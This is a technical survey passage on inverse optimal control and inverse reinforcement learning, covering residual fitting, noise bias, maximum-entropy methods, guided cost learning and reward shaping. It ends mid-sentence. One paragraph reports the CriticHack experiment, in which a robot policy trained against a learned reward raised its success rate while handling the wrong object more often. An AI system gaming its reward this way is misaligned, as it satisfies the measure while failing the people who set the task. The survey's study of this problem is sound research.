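The other test added noise to the motion of the two-link arm. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, the average window grew from 65 to 289 of the 2,000 steps. The error in the weights fell from 0.0018 to 0.0010, because the stopping rule required more data when there was more noise. These are good results, but even the highest noise level was low, since 0.001 radians in a joint angle is only about 0.06 degrees. The simulated state also includes the joint velocities, which a motion-capture system does not measure.

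### Learning from scattered pieces

A camera may lose sight of a robot several times during a motion, leaving disconnected pieces of the trajectory. Each piece ends with its own unknown costate, so the observer cannot simply stack the matrices from different pieces. Liang, Jin and Mou (2020), in *Learning Objective Functions Incrementally by Inverse Optimal Control*, also eliminate this final costate.

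For one piece, the equations have the form H_1θ + H_2λ = 0. If H_2 has rank n, the best costate for any given weights is −(H_2ᵀH_2)⁻¹H_2ᵀH_1θ. Substituting it leaves equations in the weights alone:

Rθ = 0, with R = H_1 − H_2(H_2ᵀH_2)⁻¹H_2ᵀH_1

In the four-move example, H_2 is a column of ones, so the formula subtracts the average row of H_1 from each of its rows. The first two moves then give 0.25a = 0.5b, the same equation as before. A single move gives R = 0 and doesn't constrain the weights, because some value of the costate satisfies the optimality condition whatever the weights are.

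The observer adds up RᵀR over all the pieces in a matrix W, with one row and one column per feature. After that the pieces themselves can be thrown away, since W never grows. Fixing the first weight at 1, Liang and colleagues obtain the least-squares weights as

θ = W⁻¹e / (eᵀW⁻¹e)

where e is a list with a one in the first place and zeros elsewhere. With perfect data and the right features W has no inverse, because Wθ = 0 for the true weights, and the observer has to solve that equation directly. Noise usually makes W invertible.

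Liang and colleagues tried this on a simulated arm with five features and on a simulated quadrotor. The method assumes that every piece comes from the same cost. If the demonstrator's priorities changed between two pieces, combining those pieces in W gives one set of weights that may fit neither.

### A small residual can mean a distant motion

The residual measures how far the recorded motion is from satisfying the conditions for optimality, not its distance from an optimal motion. For an unconstrained cost, the residual is the slope of the cost at the recorded motion. The distance to the optimal motion also depends on how sharply the cost curves. If the cost curves only slightly, the residual can be tiny even though the optimal motion is far away.

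Suppose a person reaches along a shelf and stops at position 0.9. The observer considers two features: the squared distance to a cup at position 1, and one hundredth of the squared distance to a lamp at position 3. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to one. At 0.9, the slope of the cup feature is −0.2 and the slope of the lamp feature is −0.042, so the residual is smallest when all the weight is on the lamp. The learned cost would therefore send a robot to position 3, which is 2.1 away from where the person stopped. A cost with all its weight on the cup would send it to position 1, which is 0.1 away.

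Rescaling the lamp feature fixes this example, since its slope would be −4.2 without the factor of one hundredth. For a real arm, there may be no single scaling that works at every point of the motion. How the residuals are added up also matters, because some are slopes with respect to angles and others with respect to velocities or torques, so their units differ.

*Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* describes a surface of optimal motions. The bilevel method searches for the point on this surface nearest to the recording. A residual method also leads to a point on the surface, but it may be a different one unless the recording is exactly optimal.

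An observer can easily check the learned weights by planning one motion with them and comparing it with the recording. However, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) note in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* that few of the many papers using residual methods do this.

### Errors that more data do not remove

Ordinary sensor noise should average out over many recordings. In a residual method some of it does not. Take the four-move problem with only an effort feature, w = 1 and a true θ of 1, so that the true moves are 0.2 and the point misses the goal by 0.2. The optimality conditions say that

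θu_t = 1 − x_4

Suppose each recorded move has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a separate sensor measures the final position. With many recordings, the least-squares estimate of θ approaches the average of u_t(1 − x_4) divided by the average of u_t². The errors cancel in the numerator, which approaches 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the denominator the errors are squared, so they add their variance of 0.01, and the denominator approaches 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The estimate therefore approaches 0.8 and stays there however many recordings the observer adds.

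The bilevel method avoids this problem here. It looks for the plan closest to the recorded moves, and the average of those moves approaches 0.2, so its estimate approaches 1. Statisticians call such an estimator consistent. Bečanović and colleagues credit Aswani and colleagues with proving that residual fitting is inconsistent under noise, and conclude that residual fitting "should not be used as it is formulated currently".

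That conclusion is too broad, because the bias is small when a robot has good sensors. In the example, the bias depends on the square of the noise relative to the signal. Errors half the size of a move lower the estimate by 20%, but errors 1% of the size of a move lower it by only 0.01%. An engineer who reads accurate positions and torques from a robot's own logs may never notice the bias.

For human motion, however, motion capture records positions, and the observer has to differentiate them twice to find accelerations and torques. If the angles arrive every 0.01 seconds with independent errors of 0.1 degrees, simple differencing produces acceleration errors of about 43 radians per second squared, while the acceleration in a smooth reach of one radian in 1.2 seconds peaks at about 4. Smoothing the recording first reduces the errors but also changes the motion whose optimality the observer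 wants to test.

In *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022), Colombel, Daney and Charpillet used singular values to study how far such results can be trusted at different noise levels. According to Bečanović and colleagues, the study found large errors in both the weights and the resulting motion with noise of only 0.1 degrees.

### Keeping the distance and dropping the planner

Bečanović and colleagues propose a compromise. Like the bilevel method, theirs minimises the distance between a predicted motion and the recording, but it solves for the motion and the weights together, with the optimality conditions as constraints. The keyframe test removed the inner loop in the same way. The method uses the recording only to compute the distance, so it doesn't have to differentiate noisy data.

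Bečanović and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated two-link arm that reaches for a point in 1.2 seconds, with five features: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and torque change. They added noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to each joint's angles, in 121 combinations of noise levels. The error in the recovered motion grew in proportion to the noise, and only a few combinations led to large errors in the weights. In some of those cases, the recovered motion was still close to the true one. They attribute the large weight errors to nearly redundant features, such as joint velocity and jerk, and expect training on several motions to help.

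The method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for a bilevel method. The bilevel search did not use gradients, so a faster version could narrow the gap. Bečanović and colleagues did not run the residual method on the same noisy data, so the comparison with it relies on the earlier study.

The approach has two weaknesses. It does not handle torque limits or obstacles, since inequality constraints make the combined problem much harder. And because it imposes only the optimality conditions, the predicted motion may be a saddle point or a maximum of the cost. Neither saddle points nor maxima occurred in these simulations, where most of the features were convex and the search began from an optimal motion. However, the learned weights were wrong in the keyframe test, which had far less data per motion.

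Residual fitting can still be useful as a last step, after another method has found the optimal motion nearest to the recording. Because that motion satisfies the conditions exactly, a residual method can compute its weights without the problems that noise causes.

### Consistent estimators

Recent work tries to keep the convexity of residual fitting while removing its bias. It replaces the local conditions with a test of global optimality. Let V(x) be the lowest cost still to come from state x, and suppose that future costs count less by a factor α at each step. The excess cost of an input is

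ψ(x, u) = θᵀφ(x, u) + αE[V(next state)] − V(x)

where E is the average over random disturbances. This is how much more the person would pay in total by choosing u now and behaving optimally afterwards than by behaving optimally throughout. It can never be negative, and it is zero for optimal inputs. A pendulum that hangs at rest satisfies the local conditions, but if swinging up is cheaper in the long run, staying put has a positive excess cost.

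*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* chooses weights θ and a function V to minimise the average excess cost of the recorded inputs, while keeping ψ nonnegative for every state and input. A constant cost would make ψ zero everywhere, so the method also requires the integral of ψ over all states and inputs to be at least one. The problem is linear in θ and V together. To compute a solution, the method approximates the unknown functions by polynomials and uses sums of squares to guarantee nonnegativity. *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) had already used a related linear formulation for nonlinear systems.

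With more recordings and higher-degree polynomials, the recorded behaviour becomes optimal for the learned cost, and if only one set of weights fits, the learned weights approach the true ones. In a test on an inverted pendulum, controllers built from the learned cost coped better with new conditions and model errors than controllers trained to copy the recorded inputs. But the method allows only for disturbances that affect the motion, and assumes that the observer sees the true states and inputs.

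*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) allows for sensor noise. The method needs only certain averages of the data, such as the average squared input, and corrects each one for the noise. In the four-move example, the average of the squared recorded moves is 0.05. If the sensor is known to contribute 0.01 of this, subtracting it gives 0.04, and the estimate of θ becomes 0.04/0.04 = 1. Corrections for higher powers work the same way but involve more terms. As a further check, the average next state must match what the dynamics predict from the current states and inputs.

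The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the observer knows the sensor's noise. If the noise in the example contributes 0.01 but the observer subtracts 0.02, the estimate becomes 0.04/0.03, or 1.33, and more data will not correct it. Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating the sensor to find the noise distribution. They also prove that the averages approach their true values only to within an error that depends on how well polynomials can represent the dynamics.

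Better polynomials need many more coefficients. A polynomial of degree four has 210 coefficients for an arm with four state variables and two inputs, and 5,985 for a quadrotor with 13 state variables and four inputs. Both methods also assume that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy over an infinite horizon, with no final-state penalty. This assumption fits a robot that keeps a pole balanced, but not a person who reaches for a cup and stops after a second.

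## Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) comes from computer science and infers a reward instead of a cost. It usually uses an infinite horizon on which later rewards count for less. Researchers disagree about whether IRL still differs from inverse optimal control.

### Two names

*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) and *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion* (Park and Levine) treat inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as synonyms. Others distinguish them by origin and by model. In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) write that IRL assumes a Markov decision process, whereas inverse optimal control assumes a state-space model such as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). They add that the two fields have since merged.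 In *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning*, Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi (2020) describe IRL as the modern branch of inverse optimal control.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "inverse optimal control" to mean learning a map from states to actions. Most roboticists would call that map a policy and the task imitation, so it helps to check what a method returns before relying on its label.

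Arora and Doshi define a Markov decision process as having a finite set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor like α in the previous section. The table compares the typical problem in each field.

| | Inverse optimal control in robotics | Early inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Known equations | Known transition probabilities (often unknown in later work) |
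| Randomness | Usually none | The next state is random |
| States and inputs | Continuous | Discrete |
| Horizon | Finite, often with a final-state penalty | Infinite and discounted |
| What the observer sees | One or a few trajectories | A complete policy, or a set of trajectories |
| What the method returns | Weights of a cost | A reward, often with a policy that maximises it |

Much work does not fit these distinctions. The consistent estimators in the previous section are called inverse optimal control but allow random dynamics and an infinite horizon, and some of the best-known IRL studies use deterministic dynamics.

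### A controller first and a cost afterwards

Control theorists also use "inverse optimal control" for a design technique without demonstrations, which Adams and colleagues trace to Kalman's work on optimal control laws. Engineers adopted it because the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which defines the best controller for a nonlinear system, is hard to solve. The designer starts from a control-Lyapunov function, an energy-like function V(x) that a suitable input can always reduce, and treats it as the remaining cost. This gives a stabilising controller, and the designer then works out which cost it minimises.

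Take the system ẋ = x − x³ + u and the cost ∫(l(x) + u²)dt, where l is not yet chosen. If V is the cost still to come, the best input is −V′/2, and the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation requires

l = V′²/4 − V′(x − x³)

Choosing V = 3x² gives the controller u = −3x and the cost l = 3x² + 6x⁴. Because l is never negative, the controller is optimal for a sensible cost. However, the x⁴ term comes from the x³ in the dynamics, not from a decision to penalise x⁴, so the cost does not describe anyone's aims.

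Adams and colleagues date the merger with IRL to 2012, when Aghasadeghi and colleagues brought observed trajectories into inverse optimal control. Their history leaves out Obermayer and Muckler's 1965 tracking study and the 2010 walking study by Mombaur, Truong and Laumond.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the first IRL algorithms. It characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Because there are a great many, it proposed using a linear program to find one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

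In the earlier example, a person chooses between a 4 m route to a door past some glassware and a 6 m route around it. If passing close to the glassware carries a penalty θ, always taking the long route is optimal for any θ above 2. The long route's cost is lower by θ − 2, so a widest-margin rule picks the largest θ that the engineer allows. The robot then takes the right route, but the value of θ comes from the engineer's limit and not from the person's behaviour.

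### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accepted that the true reward might never be recoverable and aimed for equally good performance. Like most of the methods in earlier sections, theirs assumes a weighted sum of known features. Write Φ for a trajectory's feature totals, so that the running cost is θᵀΦ. If the demonstrator's average totals are Φ_E and the robot's are Φ_R, the difference in average running cost is

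θᵀ(Φ_R − Φ_E)

This difference in cost is at most the length of θ times the distance between the two sets of totals. A robot with the same totals as the demonstrator therefore does equally well under the demonstrator's weights, whatever they are.

The algorithm approaches this match in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, with length at most one, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
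3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
4. Stop when the margin is small enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

When the algorithm ends, some mixture of the policies on the list nearly matches the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng prove that it needs only a few rounds, but each round requires solving a forward problem, as in the bilevel method. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application that learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

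Different motions can have the same feature totals. Suppose the only features in the four-move example are the squared moves and the squared miss. The moves 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 then have the same totals as those moves in reverse order, so a robot that starts with small moves and ends with a large one counts as a perfect match. The guarantee holds only if the features include everything the demonstrator cares about.

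People's inconsistency causes another problem. If someone takes the long route to the door on three days out of four, the average of the "passing close" feature is 0.25. A single route gives 0 or 1, so to match that average the robot has to choose at random, taking the short route a quarter of the time. If there are two long routes, each 6 m, any split of the remaining three quarters between them also matches the averages, so the averages don't determine which split to use.

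### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle this by choosing the highest-entropy probability distribution over trajectories that matches the totals. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If two 6 m routes are equivalent, the chosen distribution gives them equal probability.

The form of this distribution follows from a short calculation. Attach multipliers θ to the matching condition and μ to the condition that the probabilities sum to one, which gives

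−Σ p log p − θᵀ(Σ pΦ − Φ_E) − μ(Σ p − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each p to zero gives log p = −θᵀΦ plus a constant. The weights are thus the multipliers of the matching condition. If the cost also has a fixed part, such as a known final-state penalty, the same model reads

P(trajectory) = exp(−J)/Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−J) over all trajectories. Two trajectories with the same cost are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7.

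To learn θ, the observer maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The logarithm of the probability of one demonstration is −J − log Z. The derivative of −J with respect to θ is −Φ_E. For the other term,

−∇log Z = (1/Z) Σ Φ exp(−J) = E[Φ]

which is the average of the feature totals under the current model. The gradient is therefore a difference of feature totals:

∇log P = E[Φ] − Φ_E

If the model's trajectories have more of a feature than the demonstrations do, that feature's weight should go up. When the gradient reaches zero, the feature totals match, so this method has the same guarantee as feature matching. For deterministic dynamics, the problem is also convex, so it has no poor local optima.

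In the glassware example with one route of each kind, the short route has probability 1/(1 + exp(θ − 2)). At θ = 1 this is 0.73, but the person took the short route only a quarter of the time, so the gradient is 0.48 and θ should increase. The predicted probability matches the person's behaviour at θ = 2 + ln 3, or about 3.10. The bilevel method got stuck at θ = 1, but here a small change in θ changes the probabilities of both routes, so the search can start. If the person had always taken the long route, however, θ would grow without limit, so in practice a penalty on large weights is needed.

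The estimate also depends on how many alternatives there are. Adding a second 6 m route lowers the estimate from 3.10 to 2.41, although the person still avoids the glassware on three days out of four. Two safe routes together have a higher probability than one, so a smaller penalty can explain the same behaviour.

### Computing the averages

Ziebart and colleagues compute E[Φ] in two sweeps, because the number of trajectories on a road network grows exponentially with the horizon and listing them all is impossible. A backward sweep sums exp(−cost) over all the paths that can follow each state, which gives the probability of each action there. A forward sweep then spreads probability from the starting state to find the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these counts by the states' features and summing gives E[Φ].

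For random dynamics, they use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. It can be very inaccurate when chance matters. Suppose a safe action costs 1, and a risky one costs 0 or 4 with equal probability, or 2 on average. In the approximate model, the risky action has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5e⁻⁴ = 0.51 and the safe one has a weight of e⁻¹ = 0.37, so the probability of the risky action is 58%. If the weights were calculated from average costs, that probability would be 27%. The approximation treats a lucky outcome almost as if the person could choose it. Most of the robots in earlier sections have deterministic dynamics, so this problem does not affect them.

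### Taxi routes and map directions

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model's states were over 300,000 road segments, and its 22 features included the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

Given the start and destination, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The learned weights are easy to interpret when expressed in seconds. For example, each extra road segment added 1.4 seconds to a route's cost, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

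Route choice has since become the largest application. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Rawat and Rust also point out that economists had derived closely related formulas in a different way. In the economists' models, people always choose the best option, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that influences them. Perhaps the person with the glassware took the short route on the one day when the shelf was empty. If so, a robot that takes the short route on a random quarter of its trips has learned the wrong rule, even though its feature totals match the person's.

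### An approximation around one recording

For a robot arm, Z is an integral over all possible motions, and a grid fine enough to compute it becomes unmanageable as the number of joints grows. Levine and Koltun avoid the grid by approximating the cost near the recorded inputs u. Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the inputs and H the matrix of its second derivatives, both evaluated at the recording. For nearby inputs ũ,

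J(ũ) ≈ J(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

The exponential of a quadratic is a bell curve with a known integral, so Z has a formula:

Z ≈ exp(−J(u) + ½gᵀH⁻¹g) · (2π)^{d/2} · |H|^{−1/2}

where d is the number of inputs and |H| is the determinant of H. The negative logarithm of the recording's probability is J(u) + log Z. The two J(u) terms cancel, leaving

½gᵀH⁻¹g − ½log|H| + constant

This connects the two fields. The backward pass with the costate computes the gradient g, which residual methods make as small as possible. The term ½gᵀH⁻¹g is a squared residual weighted by the inverse curvature of the cost. For a quadratic cost, it is exactly the difference between the cost of the recorded motion and that of the best one.

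Accounting for curvature corrects the result in the shelf example from the previous section, where the plain residual put all the weight on the distant lamp instead of the nearby cup. The excess cost of stopping at 0.9 is 0.01 under the cup's cost and 0.044 under the lamp's. The term −½log|H| also favours costs that curve sharply. Together, the two terms put all the weight on the cup.

The formula is defined only if J curves upwards in every direction at the recording. This condition rules out weights that make the recording a maximum of the cost, which plain residual methods can mistakenly accept. It also makes starting weights hard to find. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature that has curvature but no slope, double its weight until the formula is defined, and then gradually reduce the weight to zero.

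Computing H⁻¹g directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs. If the method ignores the curvature of the dynamics, the time grows only linearly with the horizon. One version of the calculation is a backward pass almost identical to LQR's.

### Why an exact recording gives the wrong weight

The four-move example shows what the determinant does. Restrict the point to four equal moves of size u and set w = 1, so that J = 4θu² + (1 − 4u)². Then g = 8θu − 8(1 − 4u) and H = 8(θ + 4). For a recorded move of 0.2, the quantity to minimise is, apart from a constant,

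0.16(θ − 1)²/(θ + 4) − ½log(θ + 4)

The fraction is zero at θ = 1, the weight that makes 0.2 the best move. But the logarithm term keeps lowering the objective as the weight grows, so the minimum is at θ ≈ 2.8. A robot that planned with this weight would end at 0.59 instead of 0.8.

The estimate is wrong because the model assumes that demonstrators are noisy. The approximation doesn't contribute, since J is already quadratic in u. Under the maximum-entropy model, a demonstrator with weight θ makes moves scattered around 1/(θ + 4) with a standard deviation of 1/√(8(θ + 4)). For θ = 1, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the model allows for errors almost as large as the move itself. For θ = 2.8, the average is 0.147 and the standard deviation is 0.136. This narrower curve is higher at 0.2 than the wider one, even though the wider one is centred there.

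More recordings improve the estimate only if the moves vary as the model assumes. The estimate approaches 1 if the moves vary around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.16, but stays at 2.8 if every move is exactly 0.2, regardless of the number of recordings. Allowing the four moves to differ makes the estimate worse, raising it to about 12.9, because the model then assumes variation in three more directions where the recording has none.

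The scale of the cost controls the assumed noise. Doubling the whole cost halves the variance of the moves, whereas in earlier sections it changed nothing. Fixing w = 1 therefore sets both the penalty for missing the goal and the demonstrator's assumed precision. If the observer fixes w = 100 instead, the estimated ratio θ/w in the version with equal moves is 1.016, close to the true value of 1. If the observer learns θ and w together from an exact recording, the ratio is exactly 1, but both weights grow without limit because the data contain no noise. An engineer who takes a scale from one task and uses nearly perfect demonstrations from another should expect biased weights.

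### Driving styles and a running humanoid

The approximation uses only motions close to the recorded one, so the demonstrator need not have found the best motion overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route. In their test, a simulated point moved around a plane with one attractive region and four to avoid. When the demonstrations were only locally optimal, their method still converged on the right behaviour, while the older maximum-entropy method did not. However, their method cannot use the extra information in a demonstration that is the best overall.

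They also learned three driving styles from people using a driving simulator. Starting from the same positions as held-out human drives, the learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the human. The learned tailgater was less accurate. It averaged 97.5 km/h, against 115.3 for the human, and never got in front of another car, while the human spent 7 seconds in front of one. The learned costs were flexible nonlinear functions of the features instead of weighted sums.

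Park and Levine applied the method to a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. They represented the cost as a weighted sum and learned it from motion capture of a person running. The learned cost produced a run similar to the person's, and after a sideways push of 5,000 newtons for a tenth of a second, the humanoid recovered with a large side step. A simple cost for balance, speed and torque produced a tumbling gait.

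The learned weights are hard to interpret as preferences. The features give each foot a target position in every quarter of the stride, but many of the learned targets are several metres above the ground, so they act as directions in which to pull the foot. Another feature penalises any departure from the recorded arm swing and has the largest weight, so part of the running style is copied from the recording.

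### Sampling when the dynamics are unknown

All these calculations need a model of the robot. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, removed this requirement by estimating Z from motions that the robot has actually made. If a sampling process produces trajectory τ_j with probability density q(τ_j), then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−J(τ_j))/q(τ_j)

Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the process produces some motions more often than others.

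The choice of samples matters enormously. With θ = 1 and equal moves in the four-move example, about 95% of Z comes from moves between −0.12 and 0.52. Someone who draws moves evenly from between −5 and 5 would land in that range about 6% of the time, and the fraction shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. Earlier methods drew samples from a fixed distribution. Guided cost learning improves the samples and the cost in turn:

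1. The robot carries out some motions with its current controller.
2. The method updates the cost, lowering it for the demonstrations and raising it for the robot's own motions, with most emphasis on those that the current cost favours.
3. It fits simple linear models to the recorded motions and uses them to improve the controller for the new cost.

The gradient in step 2 is again a difference between demonstrations and model samples, and it works whether the cost function is a neural network or a weighted sum. In simulation the networks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. To constrain these flexible cost functions, Finn and colleagues penalised sudden changes in cost along a motion and encouraged a steady fall in cost during each demonstration.

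They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. In one task, the robot had to put a plate gently into a dish rack. It had cracked a plate when using a hand-written cost. In the other task, it had to pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only through a camera. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Plate | Almonds |
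|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with fixed samples, neural-network cost | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, controller trained along with the cost | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished cost | 100% | 34% |
| Guided cost learning, simpler cost without the hidden layers | not tested | 0% |

The simpler cost was quadratic in the robot's state and camera features, so it is a weighted sum. Its failure shows that raw measurements were not enough for pouring, but not whether features designed by someone who understands the task would have been enough.

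The drop from 84.7% to 34% is more serious. The usual reason for learning a cost is that a robot can reuse it in new situations, but here the reused cost failed about two times out of three when the cup moved. Finn and colleagues explain that the demonstrations covered too little of the task, so the cost was reliable only near the motions used to train it. They suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost, which solves the immediate task but gives up the main advantage over imitation.

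### Letting the planner choose the samples

When the dynamics are known, an optimal control solver can supply better samples than random exploration. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, build their method on this idea. They use a weighted sum with separate features for the running cost and the final state, and approximate Z by the demonstration plus a handful of planned trajectories. The probability of the demonstration becomes

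1/(1 + Σ exp(−θᵀ(Φ_i − Φ_E)))

where Φ_i are the totals for planned trajectory i, now including the features of its final state.

In each round, the method looks for a change in θ that makes the demonstration more probable. It then plans a motion with the new weights and accepts the change only if the plan's features or cost are closer to the demonstration's. Otherwise, it cuts the step to a quarter of its size and tries again. An accepted plan becomes a sample for the next round.

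The four-move example with a distance feature shows which way a step should change the weights. The recorded moves of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 have an effort total of 0.33 and a distance total of 1.33. If the first guess gives effort a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 0, the plan is four moves of 0.2, with totals of 0.16 and 2.16. The plan uses less effort but spends longer far from the goal, so the weight on effort should fall and the weight on distance should rise. With only one sample, the formula alone would keep pushing the weights in this direction for ever, so planning with the new weights is needed to show when to stop.

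Like the bilevel method, this method solves a forward problem for every trial step, but it gets the direction from the maximum-entropy formula, without a derivative of the planned motion. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues applied it to people pointing at a bar.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti tested the method on a simulated Kuka arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target between four obstacles. The cost function had 37 features, 18 of them for the final state, and a planner with known weights generated the single demonstration. The method used 14 trajectories in total, while two earlier sampling methods used 20 and 55.

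Under the true weights, the learned motion had a cost 13.5% higher than the best motion, compared with 17.6% higher for the competing method that used 55 trajectories. The other competing method, which used 20 trajectories, barely moved the arm. Training took 22 seconds, compared with 51 seconds for the 55-trajectory method.

When the obstacles and the target moved, the learned cost function led to a motion whose cost under the true weights was about twice the minimum. However, the motion that achieved this minimum hit the obstacles, while the learned one did not. The true weights suited only the original scene, so they are a poor way to judge motions in the new one. All the demonstrations came from a planner that was exactly optimal for the given features, so these tests give little evidence of how well the method would work with human demonstrators.

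### Weighted features beside large reward models

Since then, much of the work on robot rewards has moved to foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images and text. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods. A typical method takes a video of the robot and an instruction such as "put the plate in the rack", and returns the probability of success, an estimate of progress or a preference between two attempts. One model can provide rewards for many tasks. The survey places IRL in the era before foundation models, when each task needed its own reward.

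Liang, Lin and colleagues also tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos included cases that expose shortcuts, such as a robot that moves without achieving anything, puts an object in the wrong place, or completes a task and then undoes it. The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable, because they correlated more closely with how far along the attempt was than with the actual state of the task. When the camera could not see the decisive part of the scene, no evaluator signalled this.

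Training against such a reward can amplify its errors. The survey describes an experiment called CriticHack, in which optimising a robot's policy against a fixed learned reward raised the success rate but also the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

A weighted cost has the opposite strengths. It cannot be used to judge from a video whether a plate is in the rack, and somebody has to supply the features and measure the state. But a planner can evaluate the cost and its derivatives at every time step, which MPC has to do many times a second. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti chose weighted features over a neural network partly for this reason and partly because people can interpret the weights. The humanoid controller that Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues published in 2026 also plans with a weighted sum.

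*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes current practice as ranging from model-based to fully learned systems and notes that combining the two is often valuable. The benchmark results suggest one combination, in which a large reward model could score completed attempts, where it is most reliable, while a weighted cost guides each step of the motion.

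## When behaviour is enough to determine the weights

A weighted cost can guide a robot in a new situation only if its weights are still right there, and weights that fit the recordings well may not be. This is partly because of noise and missing features. But even with perfect recordings and the right features, two different costs can have exactly the same best motion. Rescaling the whole cost is the harmless case. Less obviously, shifting cost between the running cost and the final-state penalty can also leave the best motion unchanged.

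### Trading running cost for final cost

The best motion stays the same if, for any function ψ of the state, we add ψ(x_{t+1}) − ψ(x_t) to the running cost at every step and subtract ψ(x_{T+1}) from the final-state penalty. Over the whole motion, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving ψ(x_{T+1}) − ψ(x_0), and the change to the penalty removes ψ(x_{T+1}). The total cost therefore changes by −ψ(x_0), which is the same for every motion from a given start.

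In the four-move example, let ψ = x². Since x_{t+1} = x + u, the added term is

(x + u)² − x² = 2xu + u²

With θ = w = 1, adding half of this changes the running cost from u² to 1.5u² + xu and the penalty to (1 − x_4)² − 0.5x_4². Four moves of 0.2 now cost 0.48 along the way and −0.28 at the end. The total is still 0.20, and no other plan has a lower one. But the new penalty equals 0.5(x_4 − 2)² − 1, which is lowest at x_4 = 2, so someone who learned this version would conclude that the goal is at 2 instead of 1.

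The trade is possible only if the features can express both halves of it. A running cost with effort as its only feature has no term for xu, so it rules out the trade, while a list of all quadratic terms in state and input allows it. A quick way to find weights that no trade can change is to consider the cost of staying still. If the system can stay where it is, then x_{t+1} = x_t and the added term is zero, so a trade never changes that cost. The quadrotor in the earlier gate-flying test can hover anywhere, so no trade can alter its nine position weights. Suga's product of position and velocity is zero at rest, which is why a trade could include it.

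Fixing the final penalty h also prevents it from offsetting a change in the running cost. If the running cost is 1.5u² + xu but the penalty is still (1 − x_4)², the best moves are 0.143 and the point ends at 0.57, so a recording with moves of 0.2 rules out this cost. With a hard goal, every permitted motion ends in the same state, so ψ(x_{T+1}) is constant and the running cost can change in this way without any adjustment elsewhere. The recovery matrix can't rule out such a change either, because its unknown last costate can absorb the slope of ψ.

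Requiring costs to be nonnegative helps less than one might hope. Take the version with a distance feature, with weights of 1 on effort, 0.5 on squared distance and 1 on the squared miss. Write d for the remaining distance and let ψ = d². The running cost becomes

u² + 0.5d² + (u² − 2du) = ½(2u − d)²

and the final-state penalty disappears. This cost is never negative, and it is zero whenever a move covers half of the remaining distance, which is what the demonstrator did. It is the recorded behaviour rewritten as a cost.

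### The same trade in inverse reinforcement learning

IRL researchers call this trade reward shaping, after work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) asked whether anything else can prevent an observer from identifying the cost function. They assumed that the demonstrator chooses at random but favours lower-cost actions, much as in the maximum-entropy model, and that the observer knows the probability of every action in every state.

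For a finite horizon and deterministic dynamics, their answer in terms of costs is

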